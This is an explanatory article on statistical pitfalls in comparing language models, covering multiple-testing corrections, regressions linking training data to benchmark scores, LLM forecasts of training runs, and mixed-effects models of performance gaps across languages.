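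This is independent evidence that the two models differ in how often they produce these strings. It is weaker evidence for the groups, which concern particular contexts. For example, one group concerns "https" in Project Gutenberg addresses, but the test counted "https" anywhere. A model could also produce more tabs because it overestimates their probability everywhere.

### How many groups chance would produce

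A search through thousands of features will turn up some impressive results by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes an autoencoder with 32,000 features, where hundreds might seem to track positive or negative sentiment. Most of those findings may be false unless the analysis corrects for the number of tests.

One common correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among those accepted. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

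$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and accepts the first $k$ findings, where $q$ is the tolerated rate. For the eight strings, with $q = 0.05$, the sixth p-value is 0.03 and its limit is $6 \times 0.05/8 = 0.0375$, so all six results survive. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which requires every p-value to be below $0.05/8 \approx 0.006$, leaves three: tabs, "https" and commas.

The groups have no p-values to correct. Tjuatja and Neubig first tried a t-test, but some groups passed even though the supposedly better model was not reliably ahead on their words, so they switched to thresholds on the median. Those thresholds remove small gaps but don't measure how often large ones arise by chance. Both comparisons by size ended with 13 groups from 3,000 features, which is the number that would be expected if one feature in 230 passed by chance.

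Two models that differ only in random seed, such as two Pythia runs of the same size, would provide a baseline. BehaviorBox might well find coherent groups that separate them, since seeds disagree most on rare words. A group that separates Llama from OLMo would be stronger evidence of a difference beyond random seed if few groups of that kind separated two seeds.

False discoveries are common in related searches. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested methods in which a language model proposes patterns in another model's behaviour without a statistical test. Attempts to replicate each pattern with 100 new queries gave estimated false discovery rates of roughly 40% to 95%. The researchers then used half of the queries for the search and half to test its proposals, correcting for multiple tests. The rate fell to around the 10%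 target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. BehaviorBox works differently, so these rates do not apply to it.

The autoencoder's random seed also adds uncertainty. Tjuatja and Neubig noticed that different runs produced different groups, with some overlap among repetitive groups (such as tabs in various settings) and those with large gaps. They give no figure for the overlap. They suggest that each run may capture a different, equally correct part of the whole, and that users could combine several runs. Combining runs would also collect more chance findings. The published groups for each comparison come from a single run.

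### Whether the descriptions fit

Some groups appear several times under different descriptions. Four of the five groups on which OLMo 2 7B beat the 13B model concern references to original illustrations in notes about HTML files, and all four have the same median gap of 0.944. Other groups, such as those for a character called "Very Young Man" and for the misspelling "wich" in the signatures of one fictional author, seem to come from very few sources, so the words in them are not independent observations.

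Removing words that did not fit a group's description sometimes closed most of the gap. In the comparison of Llama 2 7B and 13B, five of the 13 groups fell below both thresholds after this removal. One of them, described as landscapes and people's interactions with the environment, had a median difference of only 0.003, so its original gap must have come largely from words the description does not cover.

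One description refers to double asterisks after quoted dialogue. The labelling prompt marked each word with asterisks on both sides, so a whitespace "word" looked like a double asterisk. Claude probably described the markup instead of the text.

Even an accurate description of the group covers only its members. The group has at most 50 members, and the text must contain many more commas before "and". To claim that the chat model predicts such commas better in general, we would need a random sample of them.

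*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an autoencoder may not be the best source of descriptions. The paper compares one with a simpler method in which a language model lists the differences between pairs of responses and summarizes the recurring ones. On 500 held-out prompts, the two methods' descriptions were about equally accurate. The simpler method reported that one version of Gemini used more tables, while the autoencoder method reported more of the pipe and hyphen characters that draw those tables.

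### From a group to an explanation

A group is best treated as a hypothesis to be tested separately. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses 60% of its text to train autoencoders, 20% to score features and 20% for the final test. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) generate descriptions from one set of prompts. A language model then uses each description to guess which of two models wrote a response to a held-out prompt. They apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple testing.

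Their procedure can fail to find any difference that passes. When they compared Llama 2 7B with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 proposed differences passed on prompts about personality and values, while about 10 of 50 passed on a set of sentence-completion prompts. Pope and colleagues caution that a description can pass without correctly explaining what causes the models to differ.

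For "to-morrow", the test would first find every occurrence in new books, whatever probabilities the models give it, and average the gap between the models within each book. If Llama is still ahead, the test would then compare "to-morrow" with equally rare words and separate its first occurrence in a book from later ones. An advantage only on later occurrences would suggest better recall of earlier text rather than better knowledge of old spelling.

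That would establish a contextual feature, but the training factor would still be unknown. Llama 2 may have trained on more old books, or its tokenizer may split "to-morrow" more conveniently. Meta has not released the training data, so outside researchers cannot count the books. The comparison of Llama 2 7B with its chat version is easier to interpret because the chat model started from the base model's weights. Any difference that also appears on new text must come from post-training, though the group does not show which stage or examples were responsible.

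## What 92 released models reveal about training choices

Outside researchers can measure what a model does well, but they often don't know what text it learned from, as with Llama 2. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) approached this problem by comparing 92 language models with public weights, using whole models as data points instead of tokens. They recorded how developers had built each model and looked for the choices that predict benchmark scores.

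Developers commonly forecast a model's loss from its number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$, using a *scaling law* such as

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}.$$

Researchers usually estimate a scaling law's constants from training runs that differ only in scale. Released models differ in many other ways, and Liu and colleagues found that a scaling law fit these models' scores better on some benchmarks than on others. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, many models' scores were far from the fitted curve. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, scores seemed to follow a U shape as scale increased.

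### The models and their data

The 92 models date from 2019 to 2024 and have between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. All are decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it. Liu and colleagues excluded models with post-training, merged models, and mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token). They counted each combination of architecture and training data once, so two sizes from one family are separate entries, but two random seeds of the same model are not.

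For each model, the researchers recorded architectural features such as the number of layers, the width, and the method for representing a token's position. They also recorded the number of training tokens, the proportion of the training data in English, and the percentages of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic text. Many developers had not published those percentages.

To estimate the missing information, Liu and colleagues generated 5,000 to 10,000 samples from each model, prompting it with only the marker that starts a document. Training pushes a model's probabilities toward the distribution of its training text, so its samples should resemble that text. If a quarter of the training documents are code, about a quarter of the samples should be code too.

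A language model then sorted the generations into the same categories. On 300 documents from real training corpora, this classifier agreed well with a human annotator (Cohen's kappa of 0.746). Among models with documented data, the share of web-like generations correlated with the true share of web text at $r = 0.916$. The published p-value, $7.55 \times 10^{-12}$, corresponds to a sample of about 28 models, so the check covers less than a third of the collection. It also can't cover models whose developers disclose nothing about their data, and the estimate is most useful for those models.

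A correlation of 0.916 means that the generations account for about 84% of the variation in web share. The percentages themselves can still differ, because halving every model's generated share would leave the correlation unchanged. Finer features, such as sentence length and the depth of grammatical structure, matched the training data less closely. Liu and colleagues therefore kept the generation features alongside the documented percentages instead of using them to fill in missing ones.

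Free generations come from the finished model, so they depend on how well it learned as well as on its training data. Documented data doesn't have this problem, because developers choose the data before training. Early in their training, for example, Chang, Tu and Bergen's models generated almost nothing but the most common tokens. If weak models generate more web-like text, the amount of such text will predict low scores even if web data does no harm.

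### Predicting a benchmark score

For a benchmark $T$ and a model $M$, the predicted score is

$$\hat{s}_T(M) = f_\theta([\mathcal{A}_M;\ \mathcal{D}_M]),$$

where $\mathcal{A}_M$ is the list of architectural features and $\mathcal{D}_M$ the list of data features. If the lists contain only the numbers of parameters and tokens, and $f_\theta$ is a power law, this becomes an ordinary scaling law.

Liu and colleagues used XGBoost for $f_\theta$. It builds a series of decision trees, each of which divides the models into groups with yes-or-no questions such as "more than 20% code?" and assigns a number to each group. Each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones, and the prediction is the sum over all trees. XGBoost can represent thresholds and interactions that a linear equation would miss. However, its predictions stay flat beyond the range of the data, so it can't forecast the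 performance of a model much larger than those it was fitted to.

They estimated the regressor's accuracy with three-fold cross-validation. They divided the models into three groups, fitted the regressor on two, and predicted the scores of the third, repeating this for each group. Within each fitting set, they used a further cross-validation to choose the regressor's settings. They measured error as the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual scores.

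The regressor started with parameters and tokens alone. Liu and colleagues then tried every other feature, kept the one that lowered the error most, and repeated this until no addition lowered it by at least 0.0001. Their "all-features" predictor therefore contains only the selected features.

The table shows the errors for nine of the thirteen settings they tested (twelve benchmarks, one of them in two versions). The median guess gives every model the median score from the fitting set, and the log-linear equation uses only parameter and token counts.

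| Benchmark | Median guess | Log-linear in scale | Trees, scale only | Trees, selected features | Reduction from added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.89 | 9.60 | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 12.26 | 4.29 | 3.93 | 3.18 | 19% |
| TruthfulQA | 3.72 | 3.40 | 2.75 | 2.29 | 17% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 13.23 | 4.91 | 4.36 | 3.67 | 16% |
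| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 15.65 | 11.03 | 6.04 | 5.10 | 16% |
| HumanEval | 11.79 | 8.61 | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14% |
| MMLU, five examples given (exam questions) | 12.25 | 8.39 | 3.97 | 3.54 | 11% |
| ANLI (whether a statement follows) | 9.48 | 5.95 | 6.18 | 5.86 | 5% |
| MathQA (mathematics questions) | 7.57 | 3.89 | 2.83 | 2.75 | 3% |

The first seven rows are in percentage points of accuracy. The ANLI and MathQA rows use the Brier score multiplied by 100. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability a model assigns to each possible answer and the correct value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. A model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to the right answer and 0.1 to each of three wrong ones has a Brier score of $0.3^2 + 3(0.1^2) = 0.12$.

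Adding features reduced the error by 3% to 28% relative to trees that used scale alone. Replacing the log-linear equation with trees, without any new features, had a larger effect on GSM8K and MMLU, reducing the error by 45% and 53% respectively. Small models score close to chance on these tests and larger ones improve sharply, a pattern that trees can fit, unlike a straight line. On ANLI, trees that used scale alone did worse than the log-linear equation, and the added features barely offset the difference.

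The figures for XNLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, are inconsistent. Its error falls from 5.11 to 4.30, or 16%, but the text reports gains of 3% to 6% on Brier-score benchmarks. The p-value of 0.014 is also surprisingly large for a drop of that size with such narrow error margins.

The selection procedure itself produces some of the improvement. It starts with the scale features and adds only features that lower the error on these 92 models, so the final error is likely to be lower even if some of the selected features fit by chance. Repeating the selection inside each fitting set, or testing the result on models released later, would give a fairer estimate.

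Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 50 random seeds and ran a paired t-test on the results, which gave $p = 2.87 \times 10^{-22}$ for LAMBADA. Every seed reuses the same 92 models, so the test shows that the difference does not depend on how the procedure divides them. It does not show whether the features would help with a different set of models.

### Which features influence the predictions

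Boosted trees have no coefficients to compare. Liu and colleagues ranked the features by SHAP values, which adapt a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. If $F$ is the set of features and $v(S)$ is the regressor's expected prediction for a model when only the features in $S$ are known, the value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

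This is the average change in the prediction when feature $j$ becomes known, over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose the regressor predicts 40% for a model with no known features, 50% with only its size known, 46% with only its code share known, and 52% with both known. Size adds 10 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 8. Code share adds 6 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 4. The two values add up to the 12-point difference between 40% and 52%.

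SHAP values are averaged over the orders in which features can be added, so they avoid the arbitrary order of entry that affected the $R^2$ figures in Chang, Tu and Bergen's study. But they still describe only how the regressor uses a feature. A feature can have a high SHAP value because it causes good performance, or because it distinguishes a group of models that perform well for another reason.

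The number of parameters and training tokens strongly influenced scores on every benchmark. Among the other features, the percentage of code in the training data was one of the most important. More code raised the predicted score on HumanEval and lowered it on ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, LAMBADA and Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. The gains on HumanEval and the losses on language tasks appeared above roughly 20% to 25% code, and Liu and colleagues suggest 15% to 25% as a reasonable balance.

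That range depends on how much a developer values each skill. For language tasks alone, Liu and colleagues put the best share at about 8%. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe 15% to 25% as optimal for natural language reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the lower figure.

Models that generated more web-like text had lower scores on TruthfulQA. Scores on that benchmark vary little, since guessing the median for every model is off by only 3.7 points on average. Models whose free generations resembled reference works or contained many question words did better on ARC Challenge and Winogrande. The Phi and SmolLM models, which their developers trained partly on synthetic data, produced many question words, perhaps because that data included questions and answers. The regressor may therefore be using question words to identify a few recent families, which differ from older models in many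 other ways.

Architectural choices unrelated to scale had little effect on the predictions, although the type of layer normalisation (which rescales values inside the network) and how the model represents token positions mattered in some cases. All the models are transformers of the same general kind, so this result does not contradict the gaps between architectures reported in earlier sections.

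### Testing the predictions with new training runs

Liu and colleagues tested the two findings about data by training their own 460-million-parameter models. The models differed in the proportions of code or web text drawn from Dolma, the corpus that also supplied text for BehaviorBox. Accuracy differences between such small models can be too small to detect, so the researchers mainly compared losses on the benchmark items.

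The results mostly agreed with the predictions. A small amount of code was best for language tasks alone, and a moderate amount gave the best balance between language and code. On TruthfulQA, accuracy followed the expected trend, but loss was slightly lower with 50% web text than with 30%. A difference that small could also come from the random seed.

These runs are stronger evidence than the regression because the experimenters set the proportions themselves, but they cover only the start of training. Each model trained on 10 billion tokens with a learning-rate schedule designed for 100 billion, and a cosine schedule keeps the learning rate at about 98% of its peak a tenth of the way through. The released models mostly trained on between 50 billion and 3 trillion tokens. A mixture that is best after 10 billion tokens may not be best after a trillion, when the model may have trained on much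 of the available code or prose several times.

The experiment also shows that the effect of code depends on what it replaces. In 10 billion tokens, raising the code share from 8% to 25% adds 1.7 billion tokens of code and removes the same amount of other text. Lower scores on language tasks could come from either change. Adding the code without removing any text would help separate the two, but the model would also train for longer.

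### What the effect of a training choice would mean

In *Drawing Causal Inferences About Performance Effects in NLP*, Wankmüller (2022) gives a definition that shows what the regression lacks. She treats the whole procedure that produces a model, including its data, preprocessing, settings and training, as a *processing system* $s$. Suppose someone runs this procedure once with method A and once with method B, leaving everything else the same. The *individual treatment effect* is the difference in expected error,

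$$\tau_s = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\mathcal{L}(y, \hat f_s^{A}(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\mathcal{L}(y, \hat f_s^{B}(x))\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error of a prediction and the expectation covers all the data points the task could contain. The *average treatment effect* is $\mathbb{E}_s[\tau_s]$, the mean over a population of systems.

The individual effects may differ in size or even direction. More code might help a large model trained on plenty of other text and hurt a small one trained on little. To estimate the average effect, a researcher has to define a population of systems, draw a random sample from it, and run each system with both methods. The researcher can instead assign each system to one of the two methods at random. Because training is expensive, Wankmüller suggests starting with a narrow population. She also suggests using less of the budget to find the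 best settings and more to repeat runs, since a method's average result over a range of settings is more informative than its best result.

By this definition, the runs with 460 million parameters estimate individual effects for one system. None of them estimates an average over recipes like those of the 92 released models, and the database rarely contains two models that differ only in their share of code. It mainly allows comparisons between developers who chose more code and developers who chose less. Write $Y^A$ for a model's score with much code and $Y^B$ for its score with little. Then

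$$\mathbb{E}[Y^A \mid A] - \mathbb{E}[Y^B \mid B] = \mathbb{E}[Y^A - Y^B \mid A] + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y^B \mid A] - \mathbb{E}[Y^B \mid B]\big).$$

The left side is the observed difference between the two groups. On the right, the first term is the effect of code on the models that had much of it. The term in parentheses is the difference the groups would have shown if both had little code. Suppose the models with much code average 60% on LAMBADA, the others average 66%, and the first group would have averaged 62% with little code. Then code lowered the first group's average by 2 points, and other differences between the groups account for the remaining 4.

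Such differences are likely because a developer who wants a coding assistant may add code, choose technical web pages and leave out fiction in the same project. Newer models also tend to combine more training tokens, better filtering and newer architectural components, so the regressor can wrongly attribute other improvements from 2023 to a feature that became popular that year. It can adjust for the choices recorded in the database, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the database may omit relevant details, particularly about optimization.

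Developers' choices about which models to release can create an apparent trade-off between skills even when training creates none. If half of 100 models are good at code and half are good at language, with no connection between the two skills, 25 will be bad at both. If developers release all the others, only half of the released models that are good at code will be good at language, compared with all of those that are bad at code. Liu and colleagues note that such selection is likely. Their own training runs are not subject to it, so they are better evidence that the trade-off is real.

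*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* sometimes uses causal language for its findings. Its abstract refers to the "negative impact" of web data on truthfulness, and a heading describes too much code as "harmful". But its limitations section calls the analyses observational and says that causal claims require experiments. Both findings from the 92 models are therefore more accurately described as associations.

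### Why 92 models are not 92 independent cases

Models from one family usually share their data, tokenizer, architecture and developers. All the Pythia models, for instance, were trained on The Pile, so including more sizes adds little information about the effect of data composition. If families averaged four models each, the 92 models would represent only 23 data recipes.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. When $n$ observations come in groups of $m$, and observations in the same group correlate at $\rho$, the average of them all is about as precise as an average of

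$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. With 92 models in groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 37. For a feature that never varies within a family, such as the percentage of code, the number of families is a better guide. A mixed-effects model can represent this structure with a term for each family, but boosted trees have no such term.

Shared recipes also affect cross-validation. If one Pythia model is in the test set and its siblings are in the fitting set, the regressor can predict its score from features that identify the family. Even the scale features can help identify it, because every Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The main description of the three folds doesn't mention grouping by family. Without grouping, the errors in the table would measure how well the method predicts another member of a known family, and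 the errors for a new family could be considerably larger.

### When language models forecast training runs

A recent study shows how much this kind of familiarity can matter. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 logged training runs and asked whether language models could predict how they would end. The forecaster sees the first 20% of a run's loss or reward curve, along with its settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicts the rest. Their skill score is

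$$S = 1 - R,$$

where $R$ is the geometric mean, over runs, of the forecast's error divided by the error of simply repeating the last observed value. They average within groups of similar runs before averaging across groups. A skill of 0 means the forecast is no better than repeating the last value, and 1 means it is perfect.

On loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher (0.66) than LC-PFN (0.62), a neural network that extrapolates curves without any information about the experiment. On noisy reward curves from reinforcement learning, the best language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 0.43 and LC-PFN scored 0.13.

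For predictors that learn from past runs, Zhao and colleagues varied how closely those runs were related to the test run. A *sweep* is a set of runs made by varying settings such as the learning rate or model size, and a *source* is the project that logged the runs.

| Predictor | Same sweep in training data | Sweep held out | Whole source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the five past curves with the most similar start | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
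| Uses the average shape of past curves | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| NCPL, a trained neural predictor | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

All three did much better when their training data included other runs from the same sweep. They would then appear to beat every language model in the comparison, but without those runs they all fall below LC-PFN. Splitting related models at random between fitting and test sets can inflate results in the same way.

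The two right-hand columns are harder to compare. For one group of 100 fine-tuning runs, holding out the sweep left the two shape-based methods only two runs to learn from, which explains why the average shape improved when the training data came from other sources. Most of NCPL's apparent gain from 0.28 to 0.46 is random variation between training runs. The two versions had identical training data for three of the five groups, so any difference between them in those groups is random. Averaging the two versions' errors in those groups gives scores of 0.37 and 0.39.

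Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned small language models, with 2 or 9 billion parameters, to make these forecasts. Depending on the version, their skill ranged from 0.62 to 0.81 on validation runs from held-out sources, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 on runs from held-out families. "Family" here appears to mean a family of sweeps, not a model family like Llama. That would make the lower scores on held-out families strange, because a new source normally brings new sweeps and so should be at least as hard to predict.

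The likely reason is that the two validation sets contain different runs. Large language models without this fine-tuning had about half the small model's forecasting error on 41 runs from held-out sources, but 1.5 to 1.7 times its error on 74 runs from held-out families. Holding out the 74 runs from the small model's training data made no difference to the large models, so those runs must be hard to forecast. The gap between 0.62–0.81 and 0.22–0.29 therefore doesn't measure how much skill is lost on an unfamiliar family.

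Other experiments came closer to Liu and colleagues' question by testing how the forecasters used a run's description. When Zhao and colleagues replaced a run's description, settings and code with those of another run from the same source, GPT-5.6 Sol's error hardly changed (ratio 0.98, 95% interval 0.83 to 1.16). The model seems to have used these details mainly to identify the kind of run, much as a regressor might use the share of code to identify a model family. Given only the settings, without the curve, it ranked the final losses of 20 runs from one source fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.82, but it often predicted the wrong level.

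They also trained 72 small models in a design that meets Wankmüller's definition for a narrow population. The runs covered every combination of three learning rates, two lengths for the final decrease in learning rate, and six seeds, each with and without a code change that froze the model's token embeddings from step 150. This produced 36 pairs that differed only in the code change, which raised the final loss by an average of 0.116 nats. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase, because final losses varied by 0.006 nats between seeds in another controlled sweep.

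The forecasters saw only the part of the curve before the change took effect. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both picked the better run in all 36 pairs, and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted an increase of 0.098 nats. Always choosing the run that was ahead at the 20% mark was right in 46% of the pairs. However, any forecaster that predicts that freezing the embeddings is harmful will get every pair right, so the 36 answers are evidence about only one training choice. Testing whether language models can predict the effects of training choices in general would require many different changes, each with its own matched runs.

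## Why models do worse in some languages

A mixed-effects model can include a term for each model family, unlike the boosted trees that Liu and colleagues used. Three studies from 2026 use mixed-effects regressions to explain why language models score lower in some languages than in others. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues) tests models on exam questions in both the original language and English translation. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues) uses the same arithmetic word problems in 15 languages. *DEPART* analyses scores on existing multilingual benchmarks.

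| | Romanou and colleagues | *DEPART* | Enevoldsen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the regression | 22, from six families | 7 | 35, from nine families |
| Languages | 91, each compared with English | 63 (54 in an appendix) | 15 |
| Items | Exam questions with the same answer everywhere | 15 of about 18 benchmarks | 100 problem templates, 20 versions of each |
| Outcome | Right or wrong | Accuracy on a benchmark | Right or wrong |

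### A crossed regression in full

Romanou and colleagues collected more than 220,000 four-option questions from 86 countries and had GPT-5.5 translate each one into English. For the regression, they kept only questions whose answer does not depend on the region, such as those in mathematics or physics, which makes a wrong answer less likely to come from missing local knowledge. Each model answered both the original and the English version of each question.

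Let $\pi_{m,i,c}$ be the probability that model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly in condition $c$, where $c$ is 1 for the original language and 0 for English. The regression predicts the *log-odds*, $\text{logit}\,\pi = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, which are 0 at a probability of 50% and 1 at 73%:

$$\text{logit}\,\pi_{m,i,c} = \left(\beta_0 + \beta_2\, c\right) + \left(\beta_1 + \beta_3\, c + b_{1,f(m)}\right)\log P_m + v_i + u_{\ell(i)} + b_{0,f(m)}.$$

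Here $P_m$ is the model's parameter count, and $\log P_m$ has its average subtracted, so it is zero for a model of average size.

| Term | Meaning | Estimate and credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_0$ | Log-odds on the English version for an average item, family and size | 0.168 [−0.112, 0.425] |
| $b_{0,f(m)}$ | How far the model's family $f$ is above or below average | One value per family |
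| $u_{\ell(i)}$ | How easy the questions from language $\ell$ are, in both versions | One value per language |
| $v_i$ | How easy item $i$ is, in both versions | One value per item |
| $\beta_1$ | Average effect of size | 0.430 [0.138, 0.727] |
| $b_{1,f(m)}$ | How much more or less family $f$ gains from size | One value per family |
| $\beta_2$ | Change from English to the original language, at average size | −0.371 [−0.616, −0.141] |
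| $\beta_3$ | How that change varies with size | 0.079 [−0.214, 0.447] |

The terms with one value per group are random effects with a mean of zero. The design is *crossed* because models from every family answer items from every language.

For an average item and model, the predicted accuracy is 54% in English and 45% in the original language. The language term $u$ applies to both versions of an item, so it doesn't measure this loss. It mostly reflects how hard the exams from that language were.

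Each family has its own slope, so size can help some families more than others. The estimates range from 0.08 for Apertus to 0.57 for Gemma. The data include only two sizes of Apertus and six of Gemma. There are six families, barely more than the minimum of about five that Harrison and colleagues recommend for a random effect.

Removing the item term shrinks $\beta_2$ from −0.371, which describes the change on a given question, to −0.285, which describes the change in average accuracy. Averaging over easy and hard items has this effect in any logistic regression. Suppose a model has log-odds of 2 of answering one English question correctly and −2 on another, and both fall by 1 in the original language. Its average accuracy falls from 50% to 39%, a drop of only 0.45 in log-odds.

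### How grouping affects an interval

Suppose 20 models answer 100 questions in English and in Swahili, and accuracy is 5 points lower in Swahili on average. The models come from four families of five. The loss varies between families with a standard deviation of 4 points, and between questions with a standard deviation of 20, because some questions translate badly. Individual answers add random variation with a standard deviation of 45 points. The variance of the average loss is then

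$$\frac{4^2}{4} + \frac{20^2}{100} + \frac{45^2}{2000} \approx 4 + 4 + 1 = 9.$$

The standard error is 3 points, so the 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 10.9. An analyst who treats the 2,000 pairs of answers as independent would instead calculate a variance of $(4^2 + 20^2 + 45^2)/2000 \approx 1.2$, which gives a standard error of 1.1 and an interval from 2.8 to 7.2, and would report a clear loss in Swahili even though the data are compatible with no loss. Testing more models from the same four families would reduce only the last of the three terms.

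Romanou and colleagues include family, language and item terms for this reason, but those terms do not fully solve the problem for $\beta_2$. The intercepts for item, language and family are the same in both versions of a question, so comparing the versions cancels them out. Widening the interval as in the Swahili example would require terms that let the loss itself vary by item, language and family.

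The published interval for $\beta_2$ is unexpectedly wide. With 20 models and only 1,000 items, the printed equation would give a standard error of about 0.02, but the interval corresponds to one of about 0.12. Romanou and colleagues used a fast approximate fitting method called ADVI, which may explain the difference. The intervals for $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ are therefore hard to interpret.

### Which features explain the gaps between languages

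*DEPART* starts with a regression that has only terms for benchmark, language and model. The standard deviation of the language term is 7.8 accuracy points on knowledge tests (90% interval 6.4 to 9.2) and 8.8 on reasoning tests (7.2 to 10.7). A second regression adds each language's script, its language family, a five-level class for the resources available in it, and its distance from English in syntax, sound system and geography. The share of the language variance that these features explain is

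$$R^2_{\text{ling}} = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{language, with features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{language, without features}}}.$$

It is 0.79 for knowledge tests (0.57 to 0.93) and 0.92 for reasoning tests (0.73 to 0.99).

Much of this may come from the script and family categories. The study's glossary lists about 18 scripts and 19 families for 63 languages, although another passage gives 7 and 8. If the larger numbers are right, many categories must contain only one or two languages, and the coefficient for such a category reflects little more than those languages' scores.

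The full regression adds tokenizer fertility, which is the average number of tokens per word, and the similarity between the model's internal representations of the language and of English. Both features depend on the model as well as the language. The table gives the change in accuracy points when each feature rises by one standard deviation, with 90% intervals.

| Feature | Knowledge tests | Reasoning tests |
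|---|---|---|
| Resource class | +2.2 [−0.5, 5.0] | +3.7 [0.2, 7.0] |
| Syntactic distance from English | −1.2 [−4.5, 2.0] | +2.5 [−1.5, 7.0] |
| Phonological distance | +0.9 [−0.4, 2.0] | +0.7 [−1.2, 3.0] |
| Geographic distance | −1.1 [−4.1, 2.0] | −0.7 [−4.4, 3.0] |
| Fertility | −2.1 [−5.0, 0.5] | −5.1 [−11.2, 0.7] |
| Internal similarity to English | +6.5 [5.1, 7.9] | +9.4 [7.4, 11.6] |

Internal similarity is the strongest predictor, but measuring it requires access to the model's hidden states, so it does not explain the gap from outside the model. It may also be a mediator, since more training text in a language could make its representations more like those of English and so improve accuracy. Controlling for similarity would then remove that part of the effect of resources. When similarity is left out, the coefficient on resource class rises to 3.8 points on knowledge tests and 5.7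 on reasoning tests, and both intervals exclude zero.

### Why each model has its own slope on fertility

*DEPART* measures fertility on professional translations of the same sentences, so differences in content do not affect it. With $F_{m,\ell}$ for the fertility of model $m$'s tokenizer in language $\ell$, the score on benchmark $t$ is

$$y_{m,t,\ell} = \beta_0 + \tau_t + \mathbf{x}_{m,\ell}^\top\boldsymbol\beta + (\beta_F + r_m)F_{m,\ell} + \alpha_\ell + u_m + v_{m,\ell} + w_{t,\ell} + s_{t,m} + \varepsilon_{m,t,\ell}.$$

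The vector $\mathbf{x}$ holds the other features, and $\tau_t$ is the benchmark's average effect. The random intercepts $\alpha$ and $u$ are for languages and models, while $v$, $w$ and $s$ are for model-language, benchmark-language and benchmark-model combinations. The random slope $r_m$ is how much fertility's effect on model $m$ differs from its average effect across models.

Tokenizers from different developers split different languages badly, and earlier research suggested that the harm varies between models. A single coefficient for all models would average over these differences. On reasoning tests, scores fall by an average of 5.1 points when fertility rises by one standard deviation, but this slope varies between models with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. A model with a slope one standard deviation below the average would lose 10.9 points, and one with a slope one standard deviation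 above it would gain 0.7. The varying slopes account for 12.1% of the score variance on reasoning tests but only 1.4% on knowledge tests.

These estimates come from seven models, including two pairs that share a tokenizer. Unlike the other two studies, *DEPART* has no term for model family, so it treats the paired models as independent.

*DEPART* uses one slope for all models for every other feature, on the grounds that a language's typology is the same for all models. That argument is weaker for resource class, because one model can depend more than another on having plenty of text in a language. Adding separate slopes for each model did not improve predictions in pilot tests, but seven models are too few to settle whether they are needed.

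### The same arithmetic problems in 15 languages

Enevoldsen and colleagues tested whether the effect of resources varies between models. They adapted the templates of GSM-Symbolic, an English benchmark of grade-school word problems with replaceable names and numbers, and native speakers checked or corrected the translations. The arithmetic is the same in every language, but the currencies, units and cultural references are local.

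Their logistic regression has random effects for model family, base model, model variant (with extended reasoning on or off), language, template, and each combination of model and language. They measure resources by the logarithm of a language's page count in Common Crawl, and typological distance by how much its grammar differs from English grammar. The estimates below are changes in log-odds for a rise of one standard deviation in each factor, except reasoning, which is either on or off. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

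| Feature | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.77 | 1.51 to 2.03 |
| Resource level | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.92 |
| Extended reasoning | 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.84 |
| Typological distance from English | −0.25 | −0.40 to −0.11 |
| Relative fertility | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Resource level × size | −0.27 | −0.31 to −0.22 |
| Resource level × reasoning | −0.20 | −0.30 to −0.10 |
| Typological distance × size | 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.07 |

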